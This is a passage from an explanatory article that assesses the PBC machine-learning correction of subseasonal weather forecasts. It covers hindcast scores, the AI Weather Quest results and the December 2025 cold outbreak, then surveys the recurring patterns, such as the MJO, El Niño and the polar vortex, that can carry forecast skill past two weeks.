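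Guan and colleagues exclude a location only if the boundary of the highest fifth is also zero, so some such places seem to remain in the test. By their formulas, the raw model and PBC avoid the penalty because they use the observed boundaries. The debiased model may incur it, because models that predict drizzle too often have hindcast boundaries above zero. This may be why the raw precipitation forecasts scored slightly better than the debiased ones. It could also explain some of PBC's gain, but only where at least a fifth of weeks are completely dry. Schloer and colleagues also warn that very dry regions can inflate relative skill scores for precipitation.

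When Dong and Mengaldo exclude all locations where quintile boundaries coincide, ECMWF's debiased precipitation forecasts score 0.048 in their week 3 and 0.021 in their week 4, so the model does seem to contain a small real signal.

Random variation between ensemble runs may have hidden that signal in the nine-year test. ECMWF ran 51 members until June 2023. Even if each run is a fair draw from climatology, the share falling in the driest fifth will typically miss 20% by

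√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 51) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points. These random errors lower the RPSS by about 1/51, or 0.02, which is enough to cancel a signal worth 0.02. Halving every departure from climatology would then raise the score from zero to 0.01, because it cuts the cost of the noise by three quarters but the benefit of the signal by only one quarter. Persistence++ can make this kind of adjustment. So PBC can turn a worthless precipitation forecast into a slightly useful one, using a signal that was already in the model.

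The pressure scores avoid most of these difficulties. Pressure has no equivalent of dry weeks, and its trend is weak, though perhaps not negligible. When Dong and Mengaldo removed the trend, ECMWF's lead over their own model in weeks 5 and 6 largely disappeared, but they caution that the estimated trends are noisy. The pressure scores are probably the best evidence in the nine-year test that a real signal from the atmosphere or ocean survives past day 19. Most of that evidence comes from the debiased model, which PBC improved by less than a third.

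Guan and colleagues break the results down by season and region. PBC improved on both the raw and debiased forecasts in every season, with about 235 target weeks in each, and improved scores across the world regions they examined. In some regions, though, the improvement was statistically significant over only one of the two baselines. The global gain therefore probably didn't come from one unusual season or a single part of the world. The breakdown doesn't show how much of the skill comes from warming, because the trend is present in every season and the team did not remove it. The results also aren't sorted by the state of the MJO or the polar vortex, so they don't show whether PBC's skill is concentrated in windows of opportunity.

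Hindsight may also have improved the results of tests on past years. PBC learned only from earlier data at each step, but its designers already knew the weather of 2016–2024 when they chose its settings. For example, they gave Persistence++ debiased probabilities for temperature and pressure but raw ones for precipitation. The method has few settings, which limits how closely anyone could have fitted it to those nine years, but only forecasts of future weather can rule out an effect of hindsight.

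## Live forecasts: the AI Weather Quest and the December 2025 cold outbreak

PBC competed in the AI Weather Quest, a live forecasting competition that ECMWF launched in August 2025. Week for week, live forecasts are stronger evidence than a test on past years, because a forecaster who submits probabilities before the weather happens can't adjust the method to suit the outcome or leave out a bad season. But the sample is much smaller, with 13 weeks in each season of the Quest compared with 939 overlapping target weeks in the nine-year test.

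### How the competition works

Each week, teams submit global forecasts giving quintile probabilities of temperature, precipitation and pressure for weeks 3 and 4, the same form as in the tests on past years. ECMWF calculates the RPSS once the weather has happened. The observations come from a near-real-time version of ERA5, and ECMWF updates the leaderboards every Friday (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Weather Quest*). Each team can enter up to three models.

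The organisers and the winners have some ties. Joshua Talib, who analyses the results for ECMWF, and Jakob Schloer, who leads ECMWF's own team in the Quest, are co-authors of the *Nature* paper. Neither is listed as a member of MicroEnsemble, the team that entered MicroDuet. Soukayna Mouatadid, who is a member, also sits on the Quest's advisory board. But the scores come from a fixed formula, and ECMWF publishes its scoring scripts and, after each season, every submitted forecast. Outsiders can therefore check the results, though it may take some work. MicroEnsemble reports on its ECMWF page that it could not reproduce the official evaluation data because it lacked access to the archive ECMWF uses.

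### Two winning seasons

In autumn 2025, 35 teams entered 60 models, according to ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025). MicroDuet came first for all three variables at both lead times. Guan and colleagues report that it also beat the debiased models of six forecast centres (ECMWF and the national centres of the United States, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Japan) and a combined forecast from all six.

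MicroDuet's lead was clearest for precipitation. It scored 0.06–0.07, while the models from all six centres scored below climatology. The combined forecast scored above zero, but MicroDuet's score was twice as high in week 3 and three times as high in week 4.

Six forecasts worse than climatology can combine into one that is better, because averaging reduces their random errors. Suppose each model contains the same real signal, which adds 0.03 to its RPSS, and random errors that subtract 0.04, for a score of −0.01. If the errors are independent, averaging six models shrinks the amount subtracted to about 0.007 and leaves the signal intact, for a score of about 0.023. Real models share some of their errors, so they gain less. But the result suggests that the centres' models already contained some information about rainfall in weeks 3 and 4. Part of MicroDuet's lead may also come from the penalty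 that debiased models can incur in very dry places.

MicroDuet's live precipitation scores are also some evidence that the designers did not fit PBC too closely to past years. In the test on 2024, PBC raised PoET's precipitation scores from 0.03–0.04 to roughly 0.06–0.07, and MicroDuet scored about the same live a year later. Overfitting should have made the live scores noticeably lower. The comparison is only approximate, because the two tests cover different weeks and slightly different systems.

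The win does not show how much PBC contributed. Guan and colleagues describe MicroDuet as the average of PBC applied to ECMWF's dynamical model and PBC applied to PoET. On its competition page, the team calls the two halves StillLearning and Huracan. Its description of StillLearning matches PBC, but its description of Huracan mentions only PoET. Either way, half of MicroDuet depends on PoET's neural networks. Huracan also needed at least 64 graphics processors, while StillLearning needed fewer than four. The team also entered both halves separately, so anyone could compare their published forecasts with MicroDuet's.

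MicroDuet won again in winter 2025–26, with the best average score across the three variables at both lead times. Among the 37 teams, it was the only model to beat the six-centre combination for every variable. If all the teams had been equally good, the autumn winner would have had about a 1 in 37 chance of winning again, so luck is unlikely to explain both wins.

ECMWF, however, described the winter leaderboard as "close at the top". LP, a team from China's Jiangsu Climate Center, came second in week 3 and third in week 4. ECMWF's AI team, AIFS, came third in week 3 and fourth in week 4. LP's leader, Lu Peng, said the team's precipitation method needed fewer than 100 extra lines of code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer.

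### What the significance test compared

Talib and colleagues applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the two seasons together, using the 26 weekly scores for each variable and lead time. The test ranks the weekly differences between two models' scores by size. If the models are equally good, the large differences should favour each of them about equally often. MicroDuet beat ECMWF's dynamical model by a statistically significant margin in all six comparisons.

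The Wilcoxon test assumes that the weeks are independent, but a warm ocean or a long dry spell can favour the same model for many weeks. A simpler test that counts only wins and losses shows how much this could matter. With 26 independent weeks, a model must win at least 19 (73%) to reach the usual 5% threshold. If the 26 weeks contain only as much information as 13 independent ones, it must win the equivalent of 11 out of 13 (85%). MicroDuet's advantage over ECMWF's model is probably real, especially as the much longer test on past years also favours MicroDuet. The Wilcoxon test does not establish that MicroDuet was better than LP, because it compared MicroDuet with ECMWF's model.

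The same analysis found that the best purely data-driven model and the best hybrid clearly outperformed ECMWF's model only for precipitation. The hybrid combines physical forecasts and past observations in one machine-learning system. Talib and colleagues note that the few machine-learning systems that significantly beat the leading dynamical models all use dynamical forecasts as input. This counts against the idea that AI has found a way around chaos, because the winning system got most of its information about the coming weeks from the kind of physical model that Lorenz's argument describes, and then corrected the probabilities.

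### Did the lead hold?

MicroEnsemble lost its lead in spring 2026. In March, ECMWF's *MAM leaderboards are out!* reported that CLINT, a European team, was ahead in week 3. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as the top scorers for spring. CMAandFDU had come second in autumn with a hybrid method.

According to the team's competition page, an issue with input data led it to submit "sub-optimal forecasts" that spring. The page lists this problem under StillLearning, the half of MicroDuet that uses PBC. A power company using the forecasts that spring would have received the faulty ones, though the problem doesn't count against the mathematics of PBC. Tests on past years seldom expose this kind of failure, because researchers can repair the data before they calculate the scores.

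Guan and colleagues write in *Nature* that PBC forecasts "consistently outperform" the best alternatives in real-time competition, but the results they report cover only autumn and winter. The lapse makes that claim look too strong.

Results after spring are less clear. ECMWF's *Register for the AI Weather Quest* lists CMAandFDU, MicroEnsemble and CLINT as speakers at its annual awards webinar on 24 September. This suggests that MicroEnsemble was still among the leading teams over the full year, but it doesn't show that the team won the summer season. Autumn 2026 was a transitional season under the existing rules. ECMWF released the full results for autumn 2025 in mid-December, so the final scores for autumn 2026 probably won't be released until mid-December 2026.

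The number of models that beat climatology at both lead times rose from five in autumn to seven in winter. Talib and colleagues took this as a sign that teams were improving their systems. ECMWF's later *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026) instead attributes much of the growth to new entrants, while the number of skilful models among the regular competitors stayed fairly stable.

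The same analysis found particularly strong skill during the current ENSO event (a change in tropical Pacific temperatures and winds, as in El Niño) and during recent heatwaves outside the tropics. Scores may therefore be higher in one season than in another only because the weather was easier to predict. Comparing models over the same weeks largely avoids this problem.

Board members had also suggested sorting the scores by weather pattern, which would help show whether MicroDuet's skill comes mainly from windows of opportunity. ECMWF agreed in its *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 7 Summary of results* (2026) that this would be scientifically valuable, but said the samples might be too small for a public leaderboard. ECMWF reports that the competition will include forecasts of the MJO and the number of tropical storm days from its second year. It will also publish regional scores. These changes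 should make it easier to see where the skill comes from.

### The cold outbreak of December 2025

The team's best-known success came between the two winning seasons. In November 2025, MicroDuet's week 4 temperature forecast pointed to a mid-December cold outbreak in the eastern United States. Guan and colleagues say that they shared the forecast in real time, citing a *New York Post* article from 1 December, and that the debiased ECMWF forecast missed the outbreak. The cold arrived and, according to a FOX Weather report from 15 December that they also cite, affected more than 70 million Americans.

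This was a useful warning, and the team could not have adjusted it afterwards, but one success is only weak evidence about whether the probabilities are right. For example, if MicroDuet had given the coldest fifth a 40% chance, twice the climatological figure, the cold week would be twice as likely under MicroDuet's forecast as under climatology. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right should then favour MicroDuet by only two to one.

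To check a 40% forecast properly, one has to collect many such forecasts and see whether the event follows about 40% of the time. With 20 independent cases, the observed frequency would typically miss the true one by

√(0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. Even then, the test could only just distinguish a true frequency of 40% from one of 20%. ECMWF's miss is hard to interpret for the same reason. A model that gives cold a 20% chance should see it happen in one such case out of five.

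How the team chose the example also matters. A forecaster who covers ten regions at two lead times for 26 weeks makes 520 regional forecasts. If 5% of these are strong cold warnings issued at random, and cold weeks occur 20% of the time, about five of the 26 warnings will come true by luck. Any of those five could be presented as a success. The conference abstract by Mouatadid and colleagues describes successful forecasts of winter extremes in the eastern United States and Europe but no failures. The Quest's scores are better evidence because they cover every week.

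The outbreak is even weaker evidence for an explanation of the cold. FOX Weather blamed the polar vortex in its headline, and Cohen's domino account would place the origin further back, with early signs such as warm Arctic seas. But PBC uses neither as an input, and MicroDuet started from the same ECMWF forecasts that, after standard debiasing, missed the event. MicroDuet could therefore have been right about the cold even if Cohen was wrong about its causes.

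If, for example, a weak vortex raises the chance of a very cold week from 20% to 30%, the ordinary 20% risk accounts for two thirds of that 30%. To measure the effect, researchers would need data from many winters, including those when a weak vortex brought no cold. A correct forecast could support the causal explanation more directly if the forecaster had named the precursors in advance and said what would happen without them, but it would still be only one case.

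### ECMWF's AI model goes live

ECMWF's experimental AIFS-SUBS forecasts, announced on 4 December 2026, amount to a public live test of its AI model. Anyone can see the forecast charts on ECMWF's website and download the model. Snell explains that AIFS-SUBS advances the weather in 24-hour steps, whereas ECMWF's shorter-range AI model uses six-hour steps. It therefore needs only a quarter as many steps to reach week six, which limits the build-up of errors. It also represents more of the stratosphere and tracks heat radiated to space, which helps it follow the MJO's storms.

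According to Snell, AIFS-SUBS matches the probabilistic skill of ECMWF's dynamical ensemble from week 2 to week 6 and has markedly smaller biases. The smaller biases haven't given it a clear overall lead, perhaps because standard debiasing already removes much of the dynamical model's error. AIFS-SUBS still has room for improvement, since PBC roughly doubled its average score in 2025.

Its clearest advantage is in the tropics, where it predicts the MJO's storminess skilfully for about eight days longer than the dynamical model does. Snell also reports that 45 of its runs predicted a sudden breakdown of the polar vortex on 10 November 2026, 17 days ahead. That lead time is beyond the two-week limit for day-to-day weather, but a vortex breakdown is a very large disturbance high in the atmosphere. This is also only one event, and judging the forecast would require knowing the total number of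 runs and how often the model gives false alarms.

A forecast from 29 November favours a mild Christmas week in most of Europe, with temperatures about 1 °C above normal and somewhat more rain or snow than usual. Snell describes it as a shift in the odds, so a cold Christmas alone would not discredit the model.

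## Observation: which recurring patterns carry skill past two weeks

Guan and colleagues attribute PBC's gains to correcting systematic error and do not credit any recurring weather pattern. They sort their scores by season and region, but not by the state of the tropics or the stratosphere. Their study also did not test Cohen's explanation that "favorite patterns" are why forecasts can work past two weeks.

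In January 2026, MIT News' *Decoding the Arctic to predict winter weather* reported that the team's winning competition entry combined machine learning with Arctic diagnostics that Cohen has refined over decades, but the paper's description of MicroDuet includes no such diagnostics. The closest thing to them is in the inputs to PoET, the neural-network system behind half of MicroDuet's temperature forecast. PoET uses all the variables available from an international archive of subseasonal forecasts, including conditions in the stratosphere, so its networks may learn something about the polar vortex, though from ECMWF's forecast of it rather than from Cohen's diagnostics.

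Other researchers have measured how much particular patterns help forecasts. *Windows of Opportunity for Skillful Forecasts Subseasonal to Seasonal and Beyond* (Mariotti, Baggett and colleagues, 2020) reviews much of this work.

### The Madden–Julian oscillation

The MJO matters so much at this range because its cycle of 30 to 60 days is about as long as a subseasonal forecast. As its storms move east from the Indian Ocean, they heat the air high above them. This heating sets off Rossby waves, which are bends in the high-altitude winds that can be thousands of kilometres long. The waves travel towards the poles and change the weather outside the tropics one to two weeks later.

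Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO) storms over the Indian Ocean today may reach the western Pacific in two to four weeks and affect North America a week or two after that. The effects there are strongest when storms are unusually active over one of these oceans and unusually weak over the other. These effects may last up to five weeks, depending on El Niño. The MJO also affects the Indian, Australian and West African monsoons and parts of China.

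Dynamical models can predict the MJO with significant skill beyond 30 days, according to a 2017 study by Frédéric Vitart that Mariotti and colleagues cite. The models are worse at representing the MJO's effects on distant weather, but statistical forecasts can avoid this weakness by predicting those effects directly from the MJO. In 2018, Cory Baggett and colleagues built a model that predicts hail and tornado activity over the US Plains from the current state of the MJO alone. In favourable cases it had skill up to five weeks ahead, compared with about two weeks for dynamical models predicting similar quantities.

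Bryan Mundhenk and colleagues did much the same in 2018 for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to the US West Coast. They used the MJO and the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of about 28 months in the direction of the winds high above the equator. Their model also had skill up to five weeks ahead, but only for certain combinations of the two.

The search covered 80 combinations (eight MJO phases, two wind directions and five weekly lead times), and about four of them would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The known physical link makes luck an unlikely explanation for the whole result. Still, five weeks is the best case, and a forecaster who starts from a different MJO phase may gain nothing.

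### El Niño and La Niña

During El Niño, the eastern tropical Pacific is unusually warm, and during La Niña it is unusually cool. The change in sea temperature moves the region's heaviest storms, which send out Rossby waves and shift the jet streams, much as the MJO does. But the ocean changes far more slowly than the MJO. An event lasts for months and sometimes years, and current forecast systems can predict its development with some skill up to a year ahead.

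The state of the tropical Pacific hardly changes over a subseasonal forecast. An El Niño under way today will almost certainly still be there on day 32, so a forecaster can use the climatology of El Niño years. This helps most in the tropics. Elsewhere it depends on the region and season, and in North America it helps mainly in winter. It helps little with timing, since El Niño can raise the odds of rain in every week of January without indicating which week will be the wettest.

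Nathaniel Johnson and colleagues tested a very simple forecast of this kind in 2014, predicting winter temperature and precipitation over North America from only the long-term trend, the state of El Niño or La Niña and the phase of the MJO. Mariotti and colleagues report substantial skill to about four weeks in some regions and for some starting states. The best temperature forecasts tended to follow MJO phases 2–3 and 6–7, when the storms are over the Indian Ocean or the western Pacific. The US weather agency NOAA adopted the method for its outlooks, although its use for precipitation was at first experimental.

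Part of that skill comes from the warming trend. The rest is good evidence that forecasts can beat climatology in week four without breaking Lorenz's limit, because the method doesn't use a map of today's weather over North America.

Timothy DelSole and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they looked for the most predictable parts of a week 3–4 forecast. In winter, Inside Science reported, these parts were related to El Niño, and the MJO accounted for other predictable parts of the precipitation forecast.

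### The stratospheric polar vortex

About every other winter, large waves rising from the lower atmosphere disrupt the Arctic polar vortex. They push it off the pole or split it, and the stratosphere warms sharply within a few days. Meteorologists call this a sudden stratospheric warming. The vortex's weakened winds then spread downward over the following weeks and shift the jet stream.

The effects last because the stratosphere has to cool by radiating heat, which takes several weeks in midwinter. During those weeks, Eurasia and the eastern United States tend to be colder than normal, southern Europe wetter, and eastern Canada warmer. In the Southern Hemisphere, changes in the Antarctic vortex affect hot and dry extremes in Australia.

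In 2013, Michael Sigmond and colleagues measured the benefit by comparing a model's forecasts started at the onset of past sudden warmings with an equivalent set started at other times. The forecasts started at a warming better predicted circulation patterns, temperatures in northern Russia and eastern Canada, and precipitation over the North Atlantic. Mariotti and colleagues put the period of increased skill at three to six weeks after the event, which includes both of PBC's scoring periods.

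Predicting the warming itself is much harder. Forecasters can predict an individual event only about 10–20 days ahead, so they get the full benefit only after the vortex has broken down. ECMWF's success in November 2026, 17 days ahead, was near the upper end of this range.

The vortex can also stretch into an oval without breaking down. Waves that rise over Asia can bounce off the vortex and descend over North America, where they help bring Arctic air south. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues linked a stretched vortex to that February's cold in Texas, the disaster Winn describes at the start of MIT's announcement. There is much less evidence that stretching improves week-three forecasts than that sudden warmings do. A stretched vortex usually recovers sooner, so a forecaster has to predict the stretching itself rather than wait for it and use its aftereffects.

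### Soil moisture and snow

After a dry month, less of the sun's energy evaporates water from the soil and more heats the air. The heat dries the soil further, so a hot spell can help prolong itself. According to Mariotti and colleagues, this can improve a forecast only if the air responds to the soil, soil moisture varies enough to matter, and the soil stays unusually wet or dry for long enough. The first two conditions hold in regions such as the North American Great Plains, the Sahel, the Indus basin, much of Australia and the Pampas of South America. Unusually wet or dry soil tends to persist longest in drier places.

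In 2011, Randal Koster and colleagues reported a direct test of how much soil moisture contributes to forecast skill. Several modelling groups made two sets of summer forecasts, each running for up to two months, and compared their scores. One set started with realistic soil moisture and the other did not. Realistic soil moisture improved temperature forecasts modestly but significantly, and rainfall forecasts much less. The improvement was larger where the soil had started unusually wet or dry.

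PBC's recent-weather inputs may capture some of this memory, but it would be hard to separate from other causes of persistence, such as a warm sea near the coast.

Snow cools the air above it by reflecting sunlight, and as it melts, it absorbs heat and wets the soil. These local effects are easy to understand, but they require the snow to last until the target week. Snow's influence on distant weather is more controversial. Cohen has long argued that extensive Siberian snow in October makes a weak vortex more likely, and with it a cold winter in parts of Europe and the eastern United States. The correlation was strong in the late twentieth century, but researchers who examined earlier decades found that it came and went, and most climate models do not reproduce it. Forecasts based on other recurring patterns carry the same risk, because a pattern that has held for 30 years may not continue.

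### Midlatitude weather regimes

Mid-latitude patterns probably come closest to what Cohen means by favourites. Meteorologists sort the large-scale circulation into a few recurring weather regimes. One is blocking, in which a stationary area of high pressure diverts the usual storms. Another is the negative phase of the North Atlantic Oscillation (NAO), in which the pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores is small and northern Europe is often cold.

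In 2015, Laura Ferranti and colleagues grouped ECMWF's forecasts of up to about two weeks by regime and compared their accuracy over Europe. Forecasts in the negative NAO were the most skilful, and those involving European blocking were the least. In 2018, Ferranti and colleagues found that the ECMWF ensemble gave reliable probabilities of cold spells "well beyond one week" when the cold came with high pressure over Greenland. An active MJO could improve these forecasts significantly.

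This evidence supports forecasts for weeks three and four less strongly than it appears to. Mariotti and colleagues conclude that current models can forecast some large-scale patterns two weeks ahead, "and longer in certain cases". Regime changes are among the main causes of failed forecasts. Much of the longer-range skill seems to come from the tropics or the stratosphere, where conditions make one midlatitude regime more likely than another.

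In summer, Rossby waves can also become nearly stationary and hold the same weather in place for weeks, as in the European heatwave of 2003, the Russian heatwave of 2010 and the rapid US drought of 2012. The waves seem to start mainly from short-lived disturbances that nobody can predict far ahead. Tropical storms, dry soil or processes within the atmosphere may then strengthen them and keep them in place. If so, forecasters may be able to predict how long a heatwave will last even if they can't predict its start.

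### Why windows of opportunity disappear in an average

Forecasters can exploit these patterns only some of the time. Jaye writes in *State-dependent Forecast Skill in S2S Forecasts* that subseasonal skill is "generally very small" outside windows of opportunity. Richter and Joseph described the same variation in skill in *Eos* in 2025.

A global score hides this because it averages over every week and place. Suppose forecasts have an RPSS of 0.20 when and where a pattern has an effect, and 0.02 otherwise. The table shows the average for three invented patterns. The last occurs about as often as sudden warmings, which give roughly four weeks of better forecasts every two years, or about 4% of the time.

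| Share of weeks with an effect | Share of land affected | Share of all forecasts that benefit | Average RPSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.065 |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.031 |
| 4% | 20% | 0.8% | 0.021 |

In the last row, removing the pattern would barely change the global average, yet forecasts in the affected regions are ten times as skilful as usual during those weeks. A low global average is therefore poor evidence that nothing is predictable.

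A window is useful only if forecasters can recognize it in advance. They can observe the MJO, the Pacific and the vortex on the day they issue a forecast. They can also check how quickly the runs in an ensemble spread apart, since a slow spread suggests the atmosphere is in a more predictable state. Users would have to accept forecasts that are informative only occasionally. Mariotti and colleagues compare this with severe-weather warnings, which forecasters issue only when the danger is higher than usual. They also describe plans in Peru that would trigger early flood precautions during a strong El Niño, for example when the sea off the coast is more than 3 °C warmer than normal.

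They caution that standard calibration methods may understate the odds during such periods. PBC could have this problem, because its regression gives the model the same weight every week. Suppose the best weight for the model is 0.8 during these periods, which make up a quarter of weeks, and 0.2 at other times. If the model's forecasts vary equally in both, the regression will give it a weight of about 0.35.

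When the model raises the chance of a cold week by 20 points, the corrected forecast should then rise by 16 points in a window and 4 points outside one. Persistence++ would raise it by 7 points in either case, Debias++ would keep the full 20, and PBC's average would be 13.5, which is slightly too small in the window and much too large outside it. A good ensemble reduces the problem because its runs spread out in unpredictable weeks, which moves its probabilities back towards climatology without any correction.

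### What accompanied the earlier method's gains

The most direct evidence comes from ABC, PBC's predecessor. Mouatadid and colleagues studied its precipitation forecasts for days 15–28 over the contiguous United States in 2018–2021. They asked which climate conditions were present when ABC improved most on ECMWF's debiased forecast.

Their technique uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's reward among its members. Here the reward is ABC's gain on a particular date, and the members are the conditions at the time. The version they used, Cohort Shapley, compares that date with others that had similar conditions.

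A simplified example has two conditions, the MJO phase and the pressure pattern over the Northern Hemisphere. Suppose ABC's average gain is 5 points over all dates, 9 on dates with the same MJO phase, 7 on dates with the same pressure pattern and 15 on dates with both. The MJO adds 4 points if it comes first and 8 if it comes after the pressure pattern, so its credit is

½ × [(9 − 5) + (15 − 7)] = 6

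The pressure pattern's credit is

½ × [(7 − 5) + (15 − 9)] = 4

Together they account for the whole 10-point difference between this kind of date and an average one.

The analysis used 13 variables. The five most important were the two leading patterns of pressure in the middle of the atmosphere, the MJO phase, one pattern in the stratosphere that reflects the polar vortex, and the main pattern of sea ice. El Niño was not among them, possibly because it changes so slowly that four years contain only a few independent examples.

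ABC was most likely to benefit from the leading pressure pattern in the positive phase of the Arctic Oscillation, when pressure over the Arctic is low. For the MJO, the best phases were 2, 4, 5 and 8, and the worst was phase 1. This is physically strange because the phases form a cycle, and the storms pass through phase 1 on their way from phase 8 to phase 2. The difference may be real, but it could easily be noise.

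The MJO lag is also unclear. The paper's text gives 30 days, but its chart label gives 17, which seems more likely for a daily index. The 13-day difference is roughly two or three MJO phases.

Mouatadid and colleagues then counted how many of the 13 variables were in a favourable state on each date. The percentages they report are consistent with 418 forecasts in total. Skill here is the correlation across the map between predicted and observed departures from normal.

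| Favourable conditions | Number of forecasts | ABC's skill | Debiased ECMWF's skill | ABC's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 418 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 or more | 337 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 4 or more | 133 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 6 or more | 27 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 7 or more | 9 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

ABC's skill more than doubles from the first row to the last, which supports the idea of windows of opportunity, but the last row contains only nine forecasts. The row with four or more favourable conditions has a more useful sample. From the first row to that one, about two thirds of the growth in ABC's advantage comes from ECMWF's forecast getting worse. The favourable conditions therefore partly identify times when the standard forecast needs correcting, which are not necessarily times when the weather is more predictable. In the forecast for September 2019, on which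 the MJO had the greatest effect, ABC mainly avoided a very poor ECMWF forecast.

For the remaining 81 forecasts, which had fewer than two favourable conditions, the figures imply that ECMWF's debiased forecast scored about 0.24 and ABC only about 0.15. Mouatadid and colleagues therefore suggest using ABC when at least two conditions are favourable and the debiased forecast otherwise. Across all the dates studied, this would have raised skill from 0.21 to about 0.23.

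The same forecasts were used to choose the favourable conditions and the threshold and then to measure the improvement, so the improvement is probably overstated. Dividing 418 forecasts into tenths leaves about 42 in each group, and many of those cover overlapping fortnights. With more than 100 groups to choose from, some would look favourable by luck. A fair test would use one set of years to choose the conditions and another to score the forecasts.

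Even a successful test of that kind would not identify causes, because the conditions can affect one another. The MJO can alter the Arctic Oscillation, and El Niño can alter the vortex. Shapley values divide credit among conditions that occur together, but cannot show which of them produced the result. The analysis also concerns US rainfall and a method that predicts single values, so its list of conditions may not apply to PBC's global probability forecasts.

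### Do the dominoes fall in a predictable order?

Cohen's idea is older than PBC. Microsoft's *Is drought on the horizon?* quotes Cohen describing the work as "machine learned pattern recognition in my head", and says that Cohen approached Lester Mackey of Microsoft to see whether real machine learning could improve on it. Forecasting from past patterns was standard practice until the 1980s, when physical models began to replace it.

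The domino argument works only if today's pattern makes some later pattern more likely than usual. Recurrence alone does not make patterns predictable. A fair die keeps returning to the same six numbers, but the last throw does not help predict the next.

Suppose the atmosphere has four recurring patterns, each present a quarter of the time, and moves to a new one every week. Each pattern has a usual successor, and the other possible successors are as likely as each other. The table shows the chance of correctly predicting the pattern several weeks ahead by following the usual sequence.

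| Chance of the usual successor | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 74% | 67% |
| 70% | 70% | 52% | 41% | 35% |
| 55% | 55% | 37% | 30% | 27% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The four patterns recur equally often in every row. Forecasts for week four based on the dominoes would be excellent in the first row and useless in the last. In the third row, one domino predicts the next fairly well, but by week four the forecast is barely better than the 25% from climatology.

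The MJO is probably the best real example of Cohen's dominoes. Its storms move east in a known order, and models can follow them for about a month. Sudden warmings fit the argument only in part, because their effects are fairly predictable once the vortex has broken down, but the breakdown itself is not. Midlatitude regimes fit it worst. A ridge of high pressure kept returning to the US West Coast during California's drought of 2013–2016, but Mariotti and colleagues say researchers have not firmly established why. The ridge's recurrence alone gave forecasters little warning of when it would form or fade.

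The strongest support for Cohen comes from a statistical method called a linear inverse model. It describes the atmosphere and ocean by the strengths of a limited number of patterns, x, and estimates from past data how each affects the others:

dx/dt = Lx + noise

L is a table of these effects, and the noise stands for fast weather that cannot be predicted from the patterns. The model forecasts by carrying today's patterns forward, assuming the noise will average out. This is close to a mathematical version of the dominoes. The model's subseasonal forecasts are about as skilful as those of the leading US and European dynamical models.

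Matthew Newman and colleagues used this method in 2003 to study forecasts of high-altitude winds outside the tropics. Skill in week three depended largely on how closely the starting state matched combinations of three patterns: El Niño or La Niña, the MJO, and a recurring wave over the Pacific and North America. Forecasters can measure that match when they make a forecast, so they can tell then whether it is likely to be good.

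Cohen is right that a few recurring patterns can carry information past two weeks. This doesn't contradict Lorenz, because the method doesn't predict the details that his limit concerns. The equation includes noise because small, fast processes soon become unpredictable, and that noise eventually makes the patterns unpredictable too.

Long chains of causes are less promising. Low sea ice in the Barents Sea, for instance, may make cold winter weather more likely farther south, and Cohen's winter outlooks connect warm Arctic seas with a weaker vortex. Suppose warm seas raise the chance of a weak vortex from 40% to 60%, and the chance of a very cold week is 30% with a weak vortex and 13.3% without one. The overall chance of a very cold week then rises from 20% to only

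0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 13.3 ≈ 23%

Both links are fairly strong, but together they move the odds by three percentage points. A forecaster would need many winters to check such a small effect.

Two sequences can also favour opposite weather. This winter has the strongest El Niño on record, according to MIT News' *White Christmas?*, a summary of a *USA Today* article from 5 December 2026. Cohen told the newspaper that people generally expect El Niño to favour milder winters. But the vortex was already weak in November, which tends to favour cold in the eastern United States. In MIT News' *This winter, it's polar vortex versus El Niño. Round one starts now*, Cohen questions the assumption that El Niño is a "runaway freight train" that nothing can stop. A forecaster can know both patterns without knowing which will prevail in a given week.

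Another of Cohen's remarks goes too far in the opposite direction. *MIT Extends Weather Forecasting Window* (Sinclair, 2026) reposts a passage of the MIT announcement in which Cohen contrasts short forecasts, which use starting conditions, with seasonal ones, which use slow influences such as El Niño. "The subseasonal range can't take advantage of either of those," Cohen says, adding that forecasting at this range is in most cases like rolling dice.

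Taken literally, Cohen's remark is wrong. The position of the MJO, a broken vortex and dry soil are all starting conditions that can improve a forecast for week three or four. El Niño is a slow influence, and Johnson and colleagues used it successfully at the same range. The remark also conflicts with the domino comparison, since a forecaster cannot predict which domino will fall next without knowing which one has just fallen. Mouatadid and colleagues are more careful in the team's conference abstract, where they write that the influence of starting conditions "diminishes" and that slow influences "have not yet become dominant". Cohen's "in most cases" may be a loose way of making the same point, and it would fit the evidence that skill is concentrated in windows.

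### The test that is missing

Researchers could find out how much these patterns matter to PBC by sorting its existing forecasts into groups. For each forecast in the nine-year test, they would record the MJO phase, the state of El Niño or La Niña and the strength of the vortex on the day ECMWF issued it. They would then compare PBC with climatology and the debiased model within each group. For temperature, they should first remove the warming trend.

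The ABC results show that PBC needs to be compared with both climatology and the debiased model. If PBC beats climatology mainly when the MJO is active or the vortex has broken down, the patterns are probably supplying much of the skill. If its lead over the debiased model is about the same in every state, that lead comes mostly from correcting general errors, even if the patterns also supply skill. If the lead grows in certain states, PBC could be preserving a real signal better, or the standard forecast could be failing at those times. Both sets of scores together would distinguish these cases.

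Guan and colleagues have released their code, and the ECMWF forecasts are in a public archive, so outsiders could do this. The workflow Mouatadid and colleagues developed for ABC can analyse any forecasting model without retraining it, and can use conditions the model never received as inputs.

The main difficulty is the small number of examples. Nine years contain about 470 separate weeks. If the MJO is active in half of them, each phase has about 29 weeks, only about ten of them between December and March. Only one strong El Niño, in 2023–24, ran from start to finish within 2016–2024. If sudden warmings occur every other winter on average, there would have been about five.

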